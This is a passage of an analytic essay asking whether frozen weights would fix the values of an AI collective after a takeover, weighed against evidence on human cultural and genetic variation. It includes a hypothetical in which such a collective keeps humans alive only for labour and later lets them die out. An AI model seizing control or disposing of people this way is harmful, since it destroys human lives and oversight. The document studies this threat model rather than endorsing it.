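They also expect human groups to become individuals in their own right, much as single cells once combined into animals. This prediction has attracted most of the criticism. McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, had already pointed out that when larger individuals form, their members tend to become simpler, and that humans show little sign of this. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* objects that natural selection between societies would require them to reproduce as units, which they typically don't do. These are good reasons to doubt that human groups are becoming individuals, but they don't affect the claim about speed.

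The ancient DNA fits less well with the idea that culture has taken over from genes. Selection on immune and metabolic traits was stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming, perhaps because of new diets, denser populations and closer contact with animals. Rapid cultural change in that period seems to have sped up genetic change. Modern medicine may well preempt genetic adaptation, but culture didn't do so for most of the last 10,000 years.

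There is also a problem with using their measure to judge how tightly genes limit culture. They propose

T = C / (C + G)

where C is the share of the differences between people that culture explains and G is the share that genes explain. If culture explains 30% of the differences in some trait and genes explain 10%, T is 0.75. But the measure ignores any genetic influence that everyone shares. Copies of one AI model have identical weights, so G would be zero and any differences that came from their records would make T equal to 1, even if the weights kept those differences tiny.

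### What counts as stable

The ancient-DNA study gives a rough idea of how stable genes are over different periods. Its time unit is two generations, so a given s produces about half as much change per generation as in the example above. The median s among the selected alleles was 0.86%. At that strength, an allele that started at a frequency of 20% would reach 20.7% after three centuries, 22.5% after the thousand years that Lumsden and Wilson thought long enough for the mind to evolve, and 52% after ten thousand years.

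In a population with little migration, the first step of the argument is almost exactly right over centuries but only partly right over 10,000 years. Most of the genome would still be the same after that long, but hundreds of alleles would have become noticeably more or less common, and some of them may affect behaviour.

A human child has several dozen mutations that neither parent had, whereas the AI collective's frozen weights would be the same after ten thousand years. Over the long human record, genes changed slowly while values changed, but any change in the collective's values would happen with its weights fixed. If some of the difference between Neolithic and modern values is genetic, the human record overstates how far values can move without genetic change.

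Changes within a lifetime or a few centuries mostly avoid this problem. For example, the shift in American views on marriage is hard to attribute to genes. But these changes happen over much shorter periods than those that matter after a takeover, so we can't tell from them whether values would keep changing for ten thousand years or eventually reach some limit. The comparison would change again if the collective retrained its network on its own records, because weights and records would then alter each other much as genes and culture do in coevolution.

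## How far values differ between genetically similar peoples

The claim that human values diverged widely needs a yardstick, preferably one that also works for genes. Population geneticists measure how far groups differ with the fixation index, or FST:

FST = variance between groups / total variance

FST ranges from 0, when every group has the same mix of a trait, to 1, when everyone within a group is alike and the groups differ completely. Cultural FST is the same calculation with survey questions in place of locations in the genome and answers in place of alleles.

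Suppose two groups are the same size, and 70% of one and 30% of the other think a murdered man's family should take revenge. The overall share is 50%, and each group is 0.2 away from it, so the variance between groups is 0.2² = 0.04. The total variance of a yes/no trait is p(1 − p), where p is the overall share who say yes, or 0.25 here. FST is the ratio of the two, 0.04/0.25 = 0.16. For an allele with frequencies of 52% and 48% in the two groups, FST is 0.02²/0.25 = 0.0016.

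The FST of 0.16 for opinions about revenge is a hundred times the figure for the allele, although the gap in opinion is only ten times as wide, because FST depends on the square of the gap. It may still look small for two groups whose majorities disagree, but Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote*, note that the mathematics does not define a value of 0.01 or 0.6 as large or small. Evolutionary theorists care about FST mainly because, in simple models of altruism, it determines whether a behaviour that harms the individual and helps the group can spread.

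### Cultural and genetic distances

In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath calculated cultural and genetic FST for neighbouring countries. The cultural data came from the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about religion, family, politics and morals since 1981. *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation* (Mesoudi, 2018) gives their mean cultural FST as 0.08. The ratios for the same work in Khan's *Unitary mindfulness in collective action* imply medians of about 0.066 for culture and 0.003 for genes. The cultural median is about twenty times the genetic one, which corresponds to a gap between groups about four and a half times as wide. Bell, Richerson and McElreath warned that small Ice Age populations may have differed more genetically than modern nations do.

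In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) studied four herding peoples in northern Kenya who live more like most people in history than the citizens of modern states do. The Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana keep livestock on neighbouring land and sometimes raid one another. Handley and Mathew asked 759 of them about 49 norms covering raiding, crime and punishment, family life, cooperation and the outward signs of group membership. Cultural FST ranged from 0.087 to 0.215 between pairs of these peoples, but only from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans or territorial sections of the same people.

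For comparison, Handley and Mathew cite a genetic study of 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the largest FST was 0.002. Applying that figure to the Kenyan herders probably overstates the contrast between cultural and genetic differences, because the Rendille and Borana speak Cushitic languages, the Turkana and Samburu speak Nilotic ones, and Cushitic and Nilotic speakers have partly different ancestry. Still, the genetic FST between these peoples would have to be more than forty times the Congolese maximum to match even the smallest cultural figure.

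The differences in norms also predict whom people would help. Handley and Mathew told their subjects short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing relief food or stealing livestock. When cultural FST between the two characters' groups rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that a subject would endorse cooperating fell by nearly half. The Rendille were an exception, because they were more willing to cooperate with the Samburu, a stronger people whose friendship they need, than with another Rendille clan.

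In *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) covered far more of the world, using World Values Survey answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries. They usually sorted answers into agreement, disagreement and a midpoint if there was one. This ignores the difference between mild and strong approval, which makes their distances conservative. The table's last column shows how far two groups of equal size would have to differ on a single question, with answers split evenly overall, to give the same FST.

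| Comparison | FST | Equivalent split on one question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genes, neighbouring countries (median) | 0.003 | 53% and 47% |
| Values, United States and Canada | 0.026 | 58% and 42% |
| Values, neighbouring countries (median) | 0.066 | 63% and 37% |
| Values, United States and China | 0.150 | 69% and 31% |
| Norms, the two most different Kenyan peoples | 0.215 | 73% and 27% |
| Values, United States and Egypt | 0.234 | 74% and 26% |

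Every distance from the United States or China was below 0.3, which Muthukrishna and his co-authors take as consistent with cultures being more alike than different. But FST alone can't show that. If half the people in each of two countries supported blood revenge and half abhorred it, FST would be 0 even though neither country had a consensus.

Most disagreement about values is between members of the same group. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2015), in *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity*, analysed surveys from 76 countries and found that only 1–2% of the variance in norms, values and attitudes lay between ethnic groups in the same country. About five times as much lay between countries. The Kenyan figures are much higher, perhaps because Handley and Mathew asked about norms that matter to herders, whose communities govern much of their own lives. Desmet and his co-authors used hundreds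 of general questions, and most of their respondents lived under national schools, laws and media.

Their result makes it harder to attribute differences in values to ancestry. In countries such as the United States and South Africa, ethnic groups descend from populations that lived on different continents a few centuries ago. If ancestry strongly affected values, the differences in values between these groups should be among the largest anywhere.

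Another objection is that a large FST needn't mean there are distinct groups. Imagine a valley in which support for revenge rises steadily from 30% at one end to 70% at the other. A researcher who sampled only the two ends would get an FST of 0.16, although no village differs much from the next. Ross and Atkinson (2016), in *Cultural differentiation does not entail group-level structure*, argue that gradual geographical change can look like group structure in both genes and culture. Handley and Mathew's data give this objection some support, since cultural FST in their sample had a correlation of 0.93 with geographical distance. The objection is a problem for theories in which whole groups compete, because those theories need real boundaries between groups. It matters much less here, because people at the two ends of the valley would still differ widely in their support for revenge despite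 having similar genes.

### Could genes still explain the differences?

Genes could still contribute to the differences even when genetic FST is low and cultural FST is high. Muthukrishna and his co-authors point out that survey answers reflect genes and personal experience as well as culture. FST for the whole genome is also an average, and a few alleles, including some that affect skin colour, differ enormously in frequency between populations.

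If values depend on many genes of small effect, and selection has not pushed populations apart, the share of genetic variation in values that lies between groups should be about twice the genetic FST, because each person carries two copies of most genes. A genetic FST of 0.003 gives a share of about 0.6%. The median cultural FST between neighbouring countries is 6.6%, roughly ten times as much. Upbringing and chance also cause differences within groups, which would reduce the genetic contribution further.

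So genes could account for most of the gap only if selection had favoured different values in neighbouring countries, strongly enough to overcome the mixing of their populations. The ancient-DNA evidence can't rule this out, because it includes no direct measure of values. But this would have had to happen in many pairs of countries, some of which have had their present borders for only a few generations.

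Migration helps to explain why genes and values behave so differently. In a standard model that Mesoudi borrows from population genetics, a proportion m of each group comes from a common pool in every generation. If p is an allele's frequency in one group and p̄ its frequency overall, the frequency after migration is

p′ = (1 − m)p + m p̄

The gap between the group and the average is therefore multiplied by 1 − m each generation. If m is 1%, then after 100 generations the gap is 37% of its original size and FST is 13% of its original value. Migrants keep their genes, but they or their children can adopt local values, so the difference in values needn't shrink at all. In Mesoudi's models, a surprisingly weak tendency to copy the local majority is enough to maintain realistic differences between groups.

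### Comparisons that hold genes nearly constant

Hong Kong and mainland China have nearly the same ancestry and very different recent histories. Muthukrishna and his co-authors give a genetic FST of about 0.001 between them, compared with 0.04 between Hong Kong and Great Britain. But Hong Kong's cultural distance from China is 0.085, and Taiwan's is 0.092. Vietnam (0.057) and South Korea (0.073) are culturally closer to China, even though most people in Hong Kong and Taiwan have Han Chinese ancestry. Some of this may reflect what people are willing to tell an interviewer, since China and Vietnam are both one-party states. Even so, shared ancestry is a poor guide to whose values are most alike.

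Comparisons between countries mix the effects of culture with those of law and economics. *Identifying culture as cause* therefore recommends studying cultural borders inside a single administrative unit. Its main example is the Röstigraben, the boundary between German-speaking Switzerland and the French- and Italian-speaking regions. Part of this boundary runs through cantons, so people on both sides there have the same cantonal government. Researchers plot a behaviour against distance from the border and look for a sudden jump at the border. Climate, wealth and genes should change little over a few kilometres.

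*How culture shapes choices related to fertility and mortality* applies this method to Swiss referendums on health and fertility, in which people on both sides of the language border voted on the same proposals. In several of them, support jumped at the border. Eugster, Lalive and Zweimüller (2014), in *Do Work Attitudes Matter for Job Search?*, found that unemployed people on the French- and Italian-speaking side took about seven weeks (20%) longer to find a job, despite identical institutions and similar local labour markets. The referendum evidence is less ambiguous, because language could affect which jobs people can get but doesn't prevent anyone from voting yes.

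*Ancient genomes reveal social and genetic structure of Late Neolithic Switzerland* notes that earlier studies could distinguish German-, French- and Italian-speaking Swiss by their DNA. But with enough markers, geneticists can separate populations whose allele frequencies typically differ by only a percentage point or two. A genetic explanation would need a jump at the language border large enough to change how people vote, and no one seems to have found one.

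Migrants' descendants provide another test, because they grow up in one society with ancestry from another. Mesoudi's review found that migrants rarely adopt all the values of their new country. Their children often move a good part of the way towards those values. On measures of collectivism, the tendency to put the group before the individual, the children of Bangladeshi migrants to Britain were about halfway between their parents and white British people. In a study of migrants to the United States, 13 of 26 attitudes had shifted at least halfway towards the American average by the second generation, and 23 had by the fourth.

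Marriage with other Americans could explain some of the later change, since many people have other ancestry too by the fourth generation, but it is less likely to explain the change in the second. Some values hardly changed. British Bangladeshi children, for example, were about as religious as their parents. This needn't be genetic, because parents and mosques can teach religion in Britain as well as in Bangladesh.

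### Rapid change within one population

South Korea had little immigration for most of the twentieth century, so it is a fairly clear example of values changing within one population. Korean women had about six children each in 1960 and about 0.7 in 2023. Contraception and the cost of raising a family also affect birth rates, so the decline doesn't prove that people came to value children less. The disappearance of the preference for sons is better evidence that values changed. In 1990, when parents could use ultrasound to learn the sex of a fetus and abort girls, Koreans had about 116 boys for every 100 girls. By the late 2000s the ratio was about 106, close to the natural one. Stricter enforcement of a ban on telling parents the sex may have helped lower the ratio, but smaller families should have raised it, because parents who have fewer children have fewer chances of a son.

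Ireland decriminalised sex between men in 1993, and 62% of its voters approved same-sex marriage 22 years later. The Catholic share of the population fell from 94% in 1971 to 69% in 2022. Immigration explains part of the religious change but very little of the referendum result, because only citizens could vote.

The World Values Survey has recorded a similar change in attitudes to obedience. In each country's first survey, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis chose obedience as an important quality in children. In the most recent surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. The FST between the two countries on this question rose twentyfold, from 0.005 to 0.108, in less than forty years. Immigration changed Australia's population over that time, but many immigrants came from countries where people value obedience more, which should have slowed the change. Genetic differences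 between Australians and Pakistanis can hardly explain a disagreement that barely existed a generation or two earlier, unless they have effects that appear only under modern conditions.

Across the 76 countries with repeated surveys, 27 of 40 values diverged between 1981 and 2022. The spread between national averages on whether homosexuality is justifiable grew by 141%. The values that diverged fastest did so mostly before 2010, and countries in the same region have tended to become more alike. So values can diverge quickly, but the surveys don't show that they keep diverging indefinitely.

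### Claims about particular genes

Some researchers nevertheless think that specific gene variants help to explain national values. The best-known candidate is the serotonin transporter gene, which has a short and a long version and affects how nerve cells reabsorb the chemical messenger serotonin. In 2010 Joan Chiao and Katherine Blizinsky compared 29 countries and found that the short version was more common in more collectivist ones. They proposed that the short version makes people more vulnerable to depression under stress, and that collectivist customs spread where it was common because they protect people from stress. Marcus and Cetin argued in 2023 that gene variants predict differences in national values.

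The obvious problem is confounding, in which two things are correlated because both are related to a third. The short version is common in East Asia, but so are many other variants, including one in the EDAR gene that thickens hair and is almost absent in Europe. Across East Asian and European countries, thick hair would probably predict collectivism too. Dean Hamer and Lev Sirota made fun of this mistake in 2000 with a story about researchers who discover a gene for eating with chopsticks.

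The 29 countries are also not 29 independent pieces of evidence, because neighbouring countries share ancestors and have borrowed one another's religions and customs for centuries. The comparison may really be between a handful of regions. Dan Eisenberg and Geoffrey Hayes argued in 2011 that, for a fair test, researchers must check whether the serotonin variant predicts collectivism better than unrelated variants do. A 2019 study also undermined the proposed mechanism. Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 genes that earlier researchers had linked to depression, including the one with the serotonin variant, in samples of up to 443,264 people. As a group, the genes had no stronger association with depression than other genes did.

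Studies of overall genetic distance avoid the arbitrary choice of one gene but still have the problem of shared ancestry. *Ancestry, Language and Culture* reports a worldwide link between genetic distance and differences in values, consistent with earlier European work in which the link held after controlling for language and geography. The paper treats genetic distance as a measure of how closely populations are related, which is probably the right interpretation. Parents pass on customs along with genes, so closely related peoples would have similar values even if genes had no effect on values. The link is also modest in the data that Muthukrishna and his co-authors used, where genetic distance has a correlation of 0.21 with cultural distance from the United States and 0.37 with cultural distance from China, corresponding to about 4% and 14% of the variation.

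### The limits of the shared genome

Together, the comparisons make it very unlikely that genetic differences cause most of the differences in values between societies. That resolves one weakness in the argument from human culture, but it doesn't show how tightly the genes that everyone shares limit everyone's values. Like Waring and Wood's measure, FST can't be used to measure this, because it is based only on differences among existing people.

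Suppose some value is measured on a scale from 0 to 100. In one world, two groups average 49 and 51, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Half of the total variance is between groups, so FST is 0.5. In another world, the groups average 30 and 70, with a standard deviation of 20 within each group, and FST is again 0.5. The shared genome might be keeping everyone close to 50 in the first world and hardly limiting anyone in the second.

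We can't easily tell from surveys which world is closer to ours. Survey writers choose questions on which people are likely to disagree, and nobody asks whether parents should be indifferent to whether their children live or die. This makes values look more variable than they are. But surveys also cover only living societies, leaving out those that practised human sacrifice or exposed unwanted infants. Including them would widen the known range of human values, but the values of all the societies that have ever existed could still be a small part of the range possible for some other kind of mind.

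## What human cultures share

If the shared genome limits values tightly, some values should turn up in every society. Finding such values wouldn't prove that genes are responsible, because societies can share a value for other reasons. But a thorough search that found none would be strong evidence that the limit is loose.

### Brown's list of universals

The anthropologist Donald Brown compiled the best-known list of traits that all peoples seem to share. His 1991 book *Human Universals* presented it as a description of an imaginary tribe, the Universal People, who gossip, play, take revenge, return favours and prefer their own group to others. Brown (2017) recalls in *Human Universals (1991)* that he took up the subject partly because he, as a typical relativist, had lost a bet against a colleague's claims about universal sex differences in sexual behaviour.

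The evidence behind the list is uneven. Brown (2004), in *Human universals, human nature & human culture*, concedes that most claims of universality do not rest on rigorous sampling. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, note that Brown's 1991 book provides no data, and they treat its claims as hypotheses. Brown would now reconsider one item, the Oedipus complex, and accepts that researchers must guard against mistaking their own culture's habits for everyone's. But some famous counterexamples have also proved wrong. Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that the Hopi of Arizona had no sense of time, and Ekkehart Malotki's research refuted this in 1983.

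Even a perfect list of universals would not show what genes do. Brown gives three causes of universals. Some are ancient inventions, such as cooking, that people took with them as they spread across the world. Others reflect physical facts. For example, most people are right-handed, so cultures that prefer one hand prefer the right. Only the third cause, the structure of the human mind, is the kind of limit that the argument about frozen weights depends on.

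### Seven rules in sixty societies

Curry and colleagues tested a theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They used game theory, the mathematical study of how people's choices affect one another, to predict seven kinds of behaviour that every society would consider good. Bravery is one of them because a display of courage can settle a contest without a destructive fight.

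They sampled 60 societies from six regions in an archive of ethnographies, which are anthropologists' accounts of particular peoples. In 3,460 paragraphs, they found 962 cases in which a text presented one of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. The behaviour was presented as good in 961 of them. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid.

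Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies with a program that counted morally relevant words.

| Behaviour considered good | Human readers, 60 societies | Word counts, same 60 | Word counts, 196 others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respecting property | 90% | 85% | 76% |
| Helping family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
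| Returning favours and injuries | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Deferring to superiors | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Bravery (and generosity, in the word counts) | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 15% | 58% | 43% |

Readers found no clear statement for or against fairness in 85% of societies, so the low figure doesn't mean that those societies rejected it. Readers also found more of the seven rules in societies that had more text in the archive.

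The second study adds less than its size suggests. It shares an author with the first, and its program can count a passage towards family values because it contains the word "clan". In texts that people had already read, the program flagged 579 paragraphs for family values. The human readers had found 138, of which the program flagged 110. The study's examples are more informative. The !Kung of southern Africa attached no value to fighting and admired healers instead. Pashtun adults encouraged children to steal from other houses and praised the successful ones for self-reliance.

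Expectations could have influenced the first study as well. Two of its three readers were authors, and the third, who didn't know the hypothesis, saw only the 1,426 paragraphs that the authors had selected. The readers sometimes disagreed about whether a paragraph expressed approval at all, but none saw disapproval where another saw approval. That is reassuring about the near-unanimous result, but the instructions let the mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" count as approval, which made positive cases much easier to find than negative ones. *Morality through the lens of Confucian heritage countries* complains more broadly that psychologists use their theories to look for common patterns and so pay too little attention to what is particular to a place. *Gods are watching and so what?* warns that databases like the archive used in this study have systematic gaps and unrepresentative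 samples.

Contact between societies is a problem here, as it was in the comparisons of genes and national values. Curry and colleagues chose their sample to reduce this problem but say the sample doesn't remove it. The 60 societies include Serbs, Highland Scots and Amhara, who share Christianity, and Kurds, Hausa and Somali, who share Islam.

The theory can also absorb exceptions. Under it, a society can condemn a cooperative act that gets in the way of some greater cooperation, so the admired thieves of Chuuk count as a case of boldness outranking property. In a published comment, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked about utilitarians who see no special duty to family and anarchists who reject deference. Curry and colleagues suggested that such people may be inventing morals that are "destined perhaps to fail". If such morals do tend to fail, that would be a real limit, but Curry and colleagues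 had no evidence of how long invented morals last.

Finally, societies could all approve of the same seven rules and still behave very differently when the rules conflict. Paul Sheldon Davies's *The Diversity of Norm Psychologies* describes a survey that asked people to imagine that a close friend had hit a pedestrian while speeding, and whether they would lie in court about the friend's speed. Well over 90% of people in Canada, Switzerland and the United States said they would refuse. Only about a third did in South Korea, Russia and Venezuela, though probably nobody in any of the six countries thinks that loyalty or honesty is bad.

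### The ranking of basic values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz has studied which values people approve of and how they rank them. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) used a questionnaire in which people rated 56 or 57 values from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The researchers grouped most of these values into ten types. They had representative or nearly representative samples of adults from 13 countries, as well as data from about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 countries and about 19,000 students in 54.

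The average rankings were very similar across the three sets of samples. Benevolence, which means caring for the people one is close to, came first in all three. Self-direction (independent thought and action) and universalism (concern for everyone) came next, and power came last. The typical country correlated at about 0.9 with the average of the others. African countries were the main exception, with average correlations of 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. All the Black African samples put conformity first.

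Schwartz and Bardi tested whether neighbouring countries had copied one another. If they had, each country should resemble its own region more than the world as a whole. Outside Africa, the difference was only about 0.01. This is good evidence against local borrowing, but the test can't detect influences that reached every region. Teachers and students everywhere have spent years in broadly similar schools, and the samples of other adults came from countries with modern economies and governments.

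Countries can also differ a lot despite a high correlation. If people in one country put benevolence far above power, and people in another put it only slightly above, the correlation between the two countries could still be 1, as long as all the other gaps were smaller in the same proportion. The ten types are also very broad. Benevolence includes both honesty and loyalty, so people who rank it first can still disagree about whether to lie for the friend who was speeding.

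More concrete rules seem to change easily. For *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms, such as how to behave in an office or a park. Norms differed between societies. They were more permissive overall than in data from twenty years earlier, but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour.

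### Attempts to override common motives

Surveys can't show how hard it would be to move people away from the values they share. A few communities have tried to do this.

Kibbutzim are Israeli settlements whose members traditionally owned everything in common. The first dates from 1910. In most kibbutzim, children slept in a communal children's house from infancy and spent a few hours with their parents in the afternoon. The founders wanted to free women from domestic work and to stop families from competing with the community for people's loyalty. But parents, especially mothers, pressed to have their children sleep at home. More and more kibbutzim allowed this from the 1960s onwards, and the last ones did so in the 1990s.

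Economics doesn't explain this very well. Many kibbutzim brought their children home before the debt crisis that hit the movement in the mid-1980s, even though they had to pay to enlarge the parents' flats. Economics may better explain the decline of equal pay, which mostly lasted until the crisis. The economist Ran Abramitzky found that richer kibbutzim were more likely to keep equal pay.

The anthropologist Melford Spiro studied one kibbutz in 1951 and returned in 1975. Women who had grown up in the children's houses were turning back to family life, and he thought an inborn motive was the reason. Babies may have had a similar motive. In a 1994 study of only 48 infants, Abraham Sagi and colleagues reported that 80% of kibbutz infants who slept at home were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 48% of those who slept in children's houses.

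So a widely shared wish to be with one's own children is probably part of the explanation. But kibbutz members also lived in a country where nearly everyone else raised children at home, and those who disliked the system could move to a town. An isolated kibbutz might have kept its children's houses longer. The kibbutzim also never asked parents to stop loving their children, so they tested only a mild version of the change.

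The Shakers demanded more, since all their adult members gave up sex and marriage. Celibate Catholic orders have lasted far longer with members who had the same human dispositions, so the Shakers' decline is not clear evidence of a genetic limit. The difference was in recruitment. A community of 4,000 whose members stay for 25 years on average needs 160 new members a year to keep its size. Catholic orders could recruit from a large church whose other members had children. The Shakers depended on religious revivals and on orphans, most of whom left when they grew up. Later in the nineteenth century, factories undercut Shaker goods and towns offered poor people other ways to make a living.

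Genes help explain why celibacy appeals to few people, but competition for recruits better explains why this group nearly died out. The Hutterites, another Christian group that shares its property, marry and have traditionally had large families. A few hundred of them founded colonies in North America in the 1870s, and there are now about 50,000. Common ownership can evidently last for generations if the community produces its own members.

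### Basic values and derived ones

How much human values differ also depends on what counts as a difference. People who share a basic value (something they care about for its own sake) can derive opposite rules from it because their beliefs or circumstances differ.

The psychologist Solomon Asch argued in 1952 that many apparent moral disagreements are of this kind. Suppose the members of some society kill their parents before old age makes them frail, because they believe that the dead live forever in the body they had when they died. A loving child with that belief might do this, even though it looks like indifference to parents.

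The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a disagreement that no difference in belief could explain. While studying the Hopi in the 1940s, he learned that children caught birds and played with them on strings, often breaking the birds' legs, and that adults seldom objected. Brandt asked whether the Hopi thought birds felt no pain or would be rewarded after death. They thought neither, so he concluded that Hopi and white Americans probably had different basic attitudes to animal suffering. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams has objected that an outsider can hardly ever be sure of having understood all the relevant beliefs. Her objection is fair, but it applies equally to claims that two cultures agree.

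John Doris and Alexandra Plakias considered the question in 2008 using evidence about honour in the United States. Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett had sent employers letters from an invented job applicant who had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. Employers in the South and West replied more sympathetically than those in the North, but the regions did not differ when the applicant had stolen cars. Doris and Plakias doubted that beliefs about the facts could explain the regional difference, since everyone had read the same letter, and thought the disagreement was probably fundamental.

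Nisbett and Cohen traced the honour culture of the American South to herders who lived where the law was weak and needed a reputation for violence to protect their animals. If they are right, derived values can become basic ones, because people first valued honour as a way to protect their herds and came to value it for its own sake, even after that need had passed.

Suppose an AI collective keeps a million people alive after its takeover solely because it needs them to repair power stations. A century later, robots can do the work, and the collective lets the people die out. It now treats people completely differently, but it still has the same basic aim of keeping its machines running. Now suppose the robots never arrive, but a century of records about these people leads the copies to value them for their own sake. The collective has acquired a new basic aim, but an outside observer would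 see no change because it goes on feeding the people as before.

Frozen weights might therefore fix a collective's basic aims while the fate of humanity still depends on what the collective comes to believe. Brown describes a similar difficulty with people: a few inborn goals allow a potentially endless variety of means, and observers see the means but have to infer the goals. It is also easy to infer goals that are too vague, since every culture in history has shared a value like "live well".

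### Why heritability does not measure the limit

Twin studies commonly put the heritability of political attitudes at around 40%. It is tempting to read this as a measure of how tightly genes limit those attitudes, but heritability measures something else. In its simplest form it is

h² = V_G / (V_G + V_E)

where V_G is the variance between people that comes from their genetic differences, and V_E is the variance that comes from everything else, including culture. If everyone has the same version of a gene, it adds nothing to V_G, however much it matters. Genes build human hands with five fingers, but most people who have fewer lost them in accidents, so the heritability of finger number is low.

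The need for vitamin C is an example of a genetic limit that heritability does not measure. Most animals make their own vitamin C using a gene called GLO. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2020), in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, explain that GLO is inactive in monkeys and apes, including humans, so people develop scurvy unless they get the vitamin from food. Which sailors got scurvy depended mostly on what they ate, so the heritability of scurvy among them could have been close to zero, even though they all needed fruit or sauerkraut because they shared an inactive gene.

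Heritability also changes when culture does, even if nobody's genes change. Suppose researchers measure support for revenge on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Society | Variance from genes | Variance from culture and experience | Heritability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each clan teaches its own code | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| Regions differ moderately | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Everyone has the same schools and media | 4 | 1 | 80% |

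Genes have the same effect in all three societies, but heritability quadruples because people's upbringings become more alike. The calculation doesn't use the average level of support, so in the last society that average could fall from 70 to 30 within a generation while heritability stayed at 80%.

Culture can also reduce the genetic part of the variance. Uchiyama and colleagues note that genes which protect against parasites may affect intelligence test scores where parasites are common, but not where public health measures have removed them. They argue that heritability changes with the environment, and that behavioural geneticists overestimate the effect of genes, partly because their samples cover too narrow a range of environments.

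*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the paper in 2022 with about thirty commentaries. Some commentators asked whether heritability was worth measuring. One commentary proposed that a variant of a dopamine receptor gene makes people acquire their culture's values more readily. Claims about single genes and behaviour have a poor record, so this may well be wrong. If it were true, the variant could make people more individualistic in one country and more collectivist in another. Differences in values within each country would then be partly heritable, even though the variant didn't predispose people to any particular value.

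Heritability would be no more useful than Waring and Wood's measure for judging how tightly weights limit an AI collective's aims, because V_G is zero when every copy has the same weights.

### Tight limits and loose ones

Care for one's own children is the best candidate for a firmly fixed human value. It is hard to find a society that lacks it, and it re-emerged in the kibbutzim even among people raised under a system designed to weaken it. Returning favours, standing by one's group and some respect for property also look fairly secure, but only as general principles. The evidence suggests that people are much less fixed in whom they count as part of the group, which principle they put first when principles conflict, whether they admire fighters and how they behave in everyday situations. A minority can also live for a long time by rules that most people would find very hard to keep.

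It is less clear why the shared values have persisted. Common descent alone is unlikely to explain it. Curry and colleagues found four of the seven rules in records of the Aranda of central Australia, whose ancestors reached the continent around 50,000 years ago. A value that nothing favoured would probably have disappeared over some 1,700 generations of imperfect teaching. But the bias that preserved it need not have been strong, because even a slight one can produce near-uniformity across large societies.

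The pull could also have come from shared problems rather than genes. Any group whose members depend on one another and can take one another's belongings has a reason to reward loyalty and punish theft, so people with different inborn motives might have arrived at similar rules. We can't use human history to separate the two explanations, because every society has had both human genes and these problems. An AI collective would have some of the same problems without the genes. If its copies had to divide up computing power, they might keep rules about property for ten thousand years, whatever aims their weights inclined them towards.

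## How a fixed learner shapes culture over many generations

Experimenters can separate the effects of how people learn from the effects of the problems they face by creating small cultures in a laboratory or on a computer. In this method, called iterated learning, one learner draws a conclusion from some examples, a second learns from examples that the first produces, and so on down a chain. Linguists developed it to explain why languages share features, but the mathematics also applies to values. The method suits the case of frozen weights because the learners in a chain are usually all alike and only what they pass on can change.

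### The long-run result

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied learners who follow Bayes' rule. Such a learner starts with a prior P(h), the probability it gives to each possible conclusion h before seeing any evidence. After seeing data d, it gives h the probability

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

where P(d | h) is the probability that someone who held h would produce d, and P(d) is the average of that probability over all conclusions, weighted by the prior. The new probability, P(h | d), is the posterior.

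The learner must then choose a conclusion. One way is to sample from the posterior, so a learner who thinks A is 70% likely adopts A 70% of the time. Griffiths and Kalish proved that in a chain of samplers with the same prior, the probability that a learner holds a given conclusion approaches that conclusion's prior probability as the chain grows, whatever conclusion the chain started with.

The main step of the proof is short. Suppose the current learner holds each conclusion with exactly its prior probability. The next learner then sees data d with probability P(d), and adopts h with probability P(h | d). Adding up over all possible data gives

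Σ P(h | d) P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h) = P(h)

because the probabilities of all the data that a holder of h might produce add up to 1. So a chain that has reached the prior stays there. A standard theorem about random processes supplies the rest: if the chain can get from any conclusion to any other, and doesn't cycle between them in a fixed order, it approaches the same long-run distribution from every starting point. Intuitively, the first learner's data enter the chain once, whereas the prior has an effect at every step.

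The prior need not be innate. Griffiths and Kalish interpret it as a measure of how much evidence a learner needs before adopting a conclusion. That amount can depend on limited memory or on what the learner knows from elsewhere. A language model's prior would include everything that training had put into the weights.

### A case with two values

Suppose that each copy in an AI collective holds one of two values, A or B, and that the prior for A is 0.6. Each copy leaves its successor one note, which normally supports the writer's own value but supports the other with probability e, the error rate. The following calculation is for samplers with e = 0.1.

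1. A copy that reads a note for A adopts A with probability (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.931.
2. A copy that reads a note for B adopts A with probability (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.143.
3. The successor of an A-holder therefore adopts A with probability 0.9 × 0.931 + 0.1 × 0.143 = 0.852.
4. The successor of a B-holder adopts A with probability 0.1 × 0.931 + 0.9 × 0.143 = 0.222.

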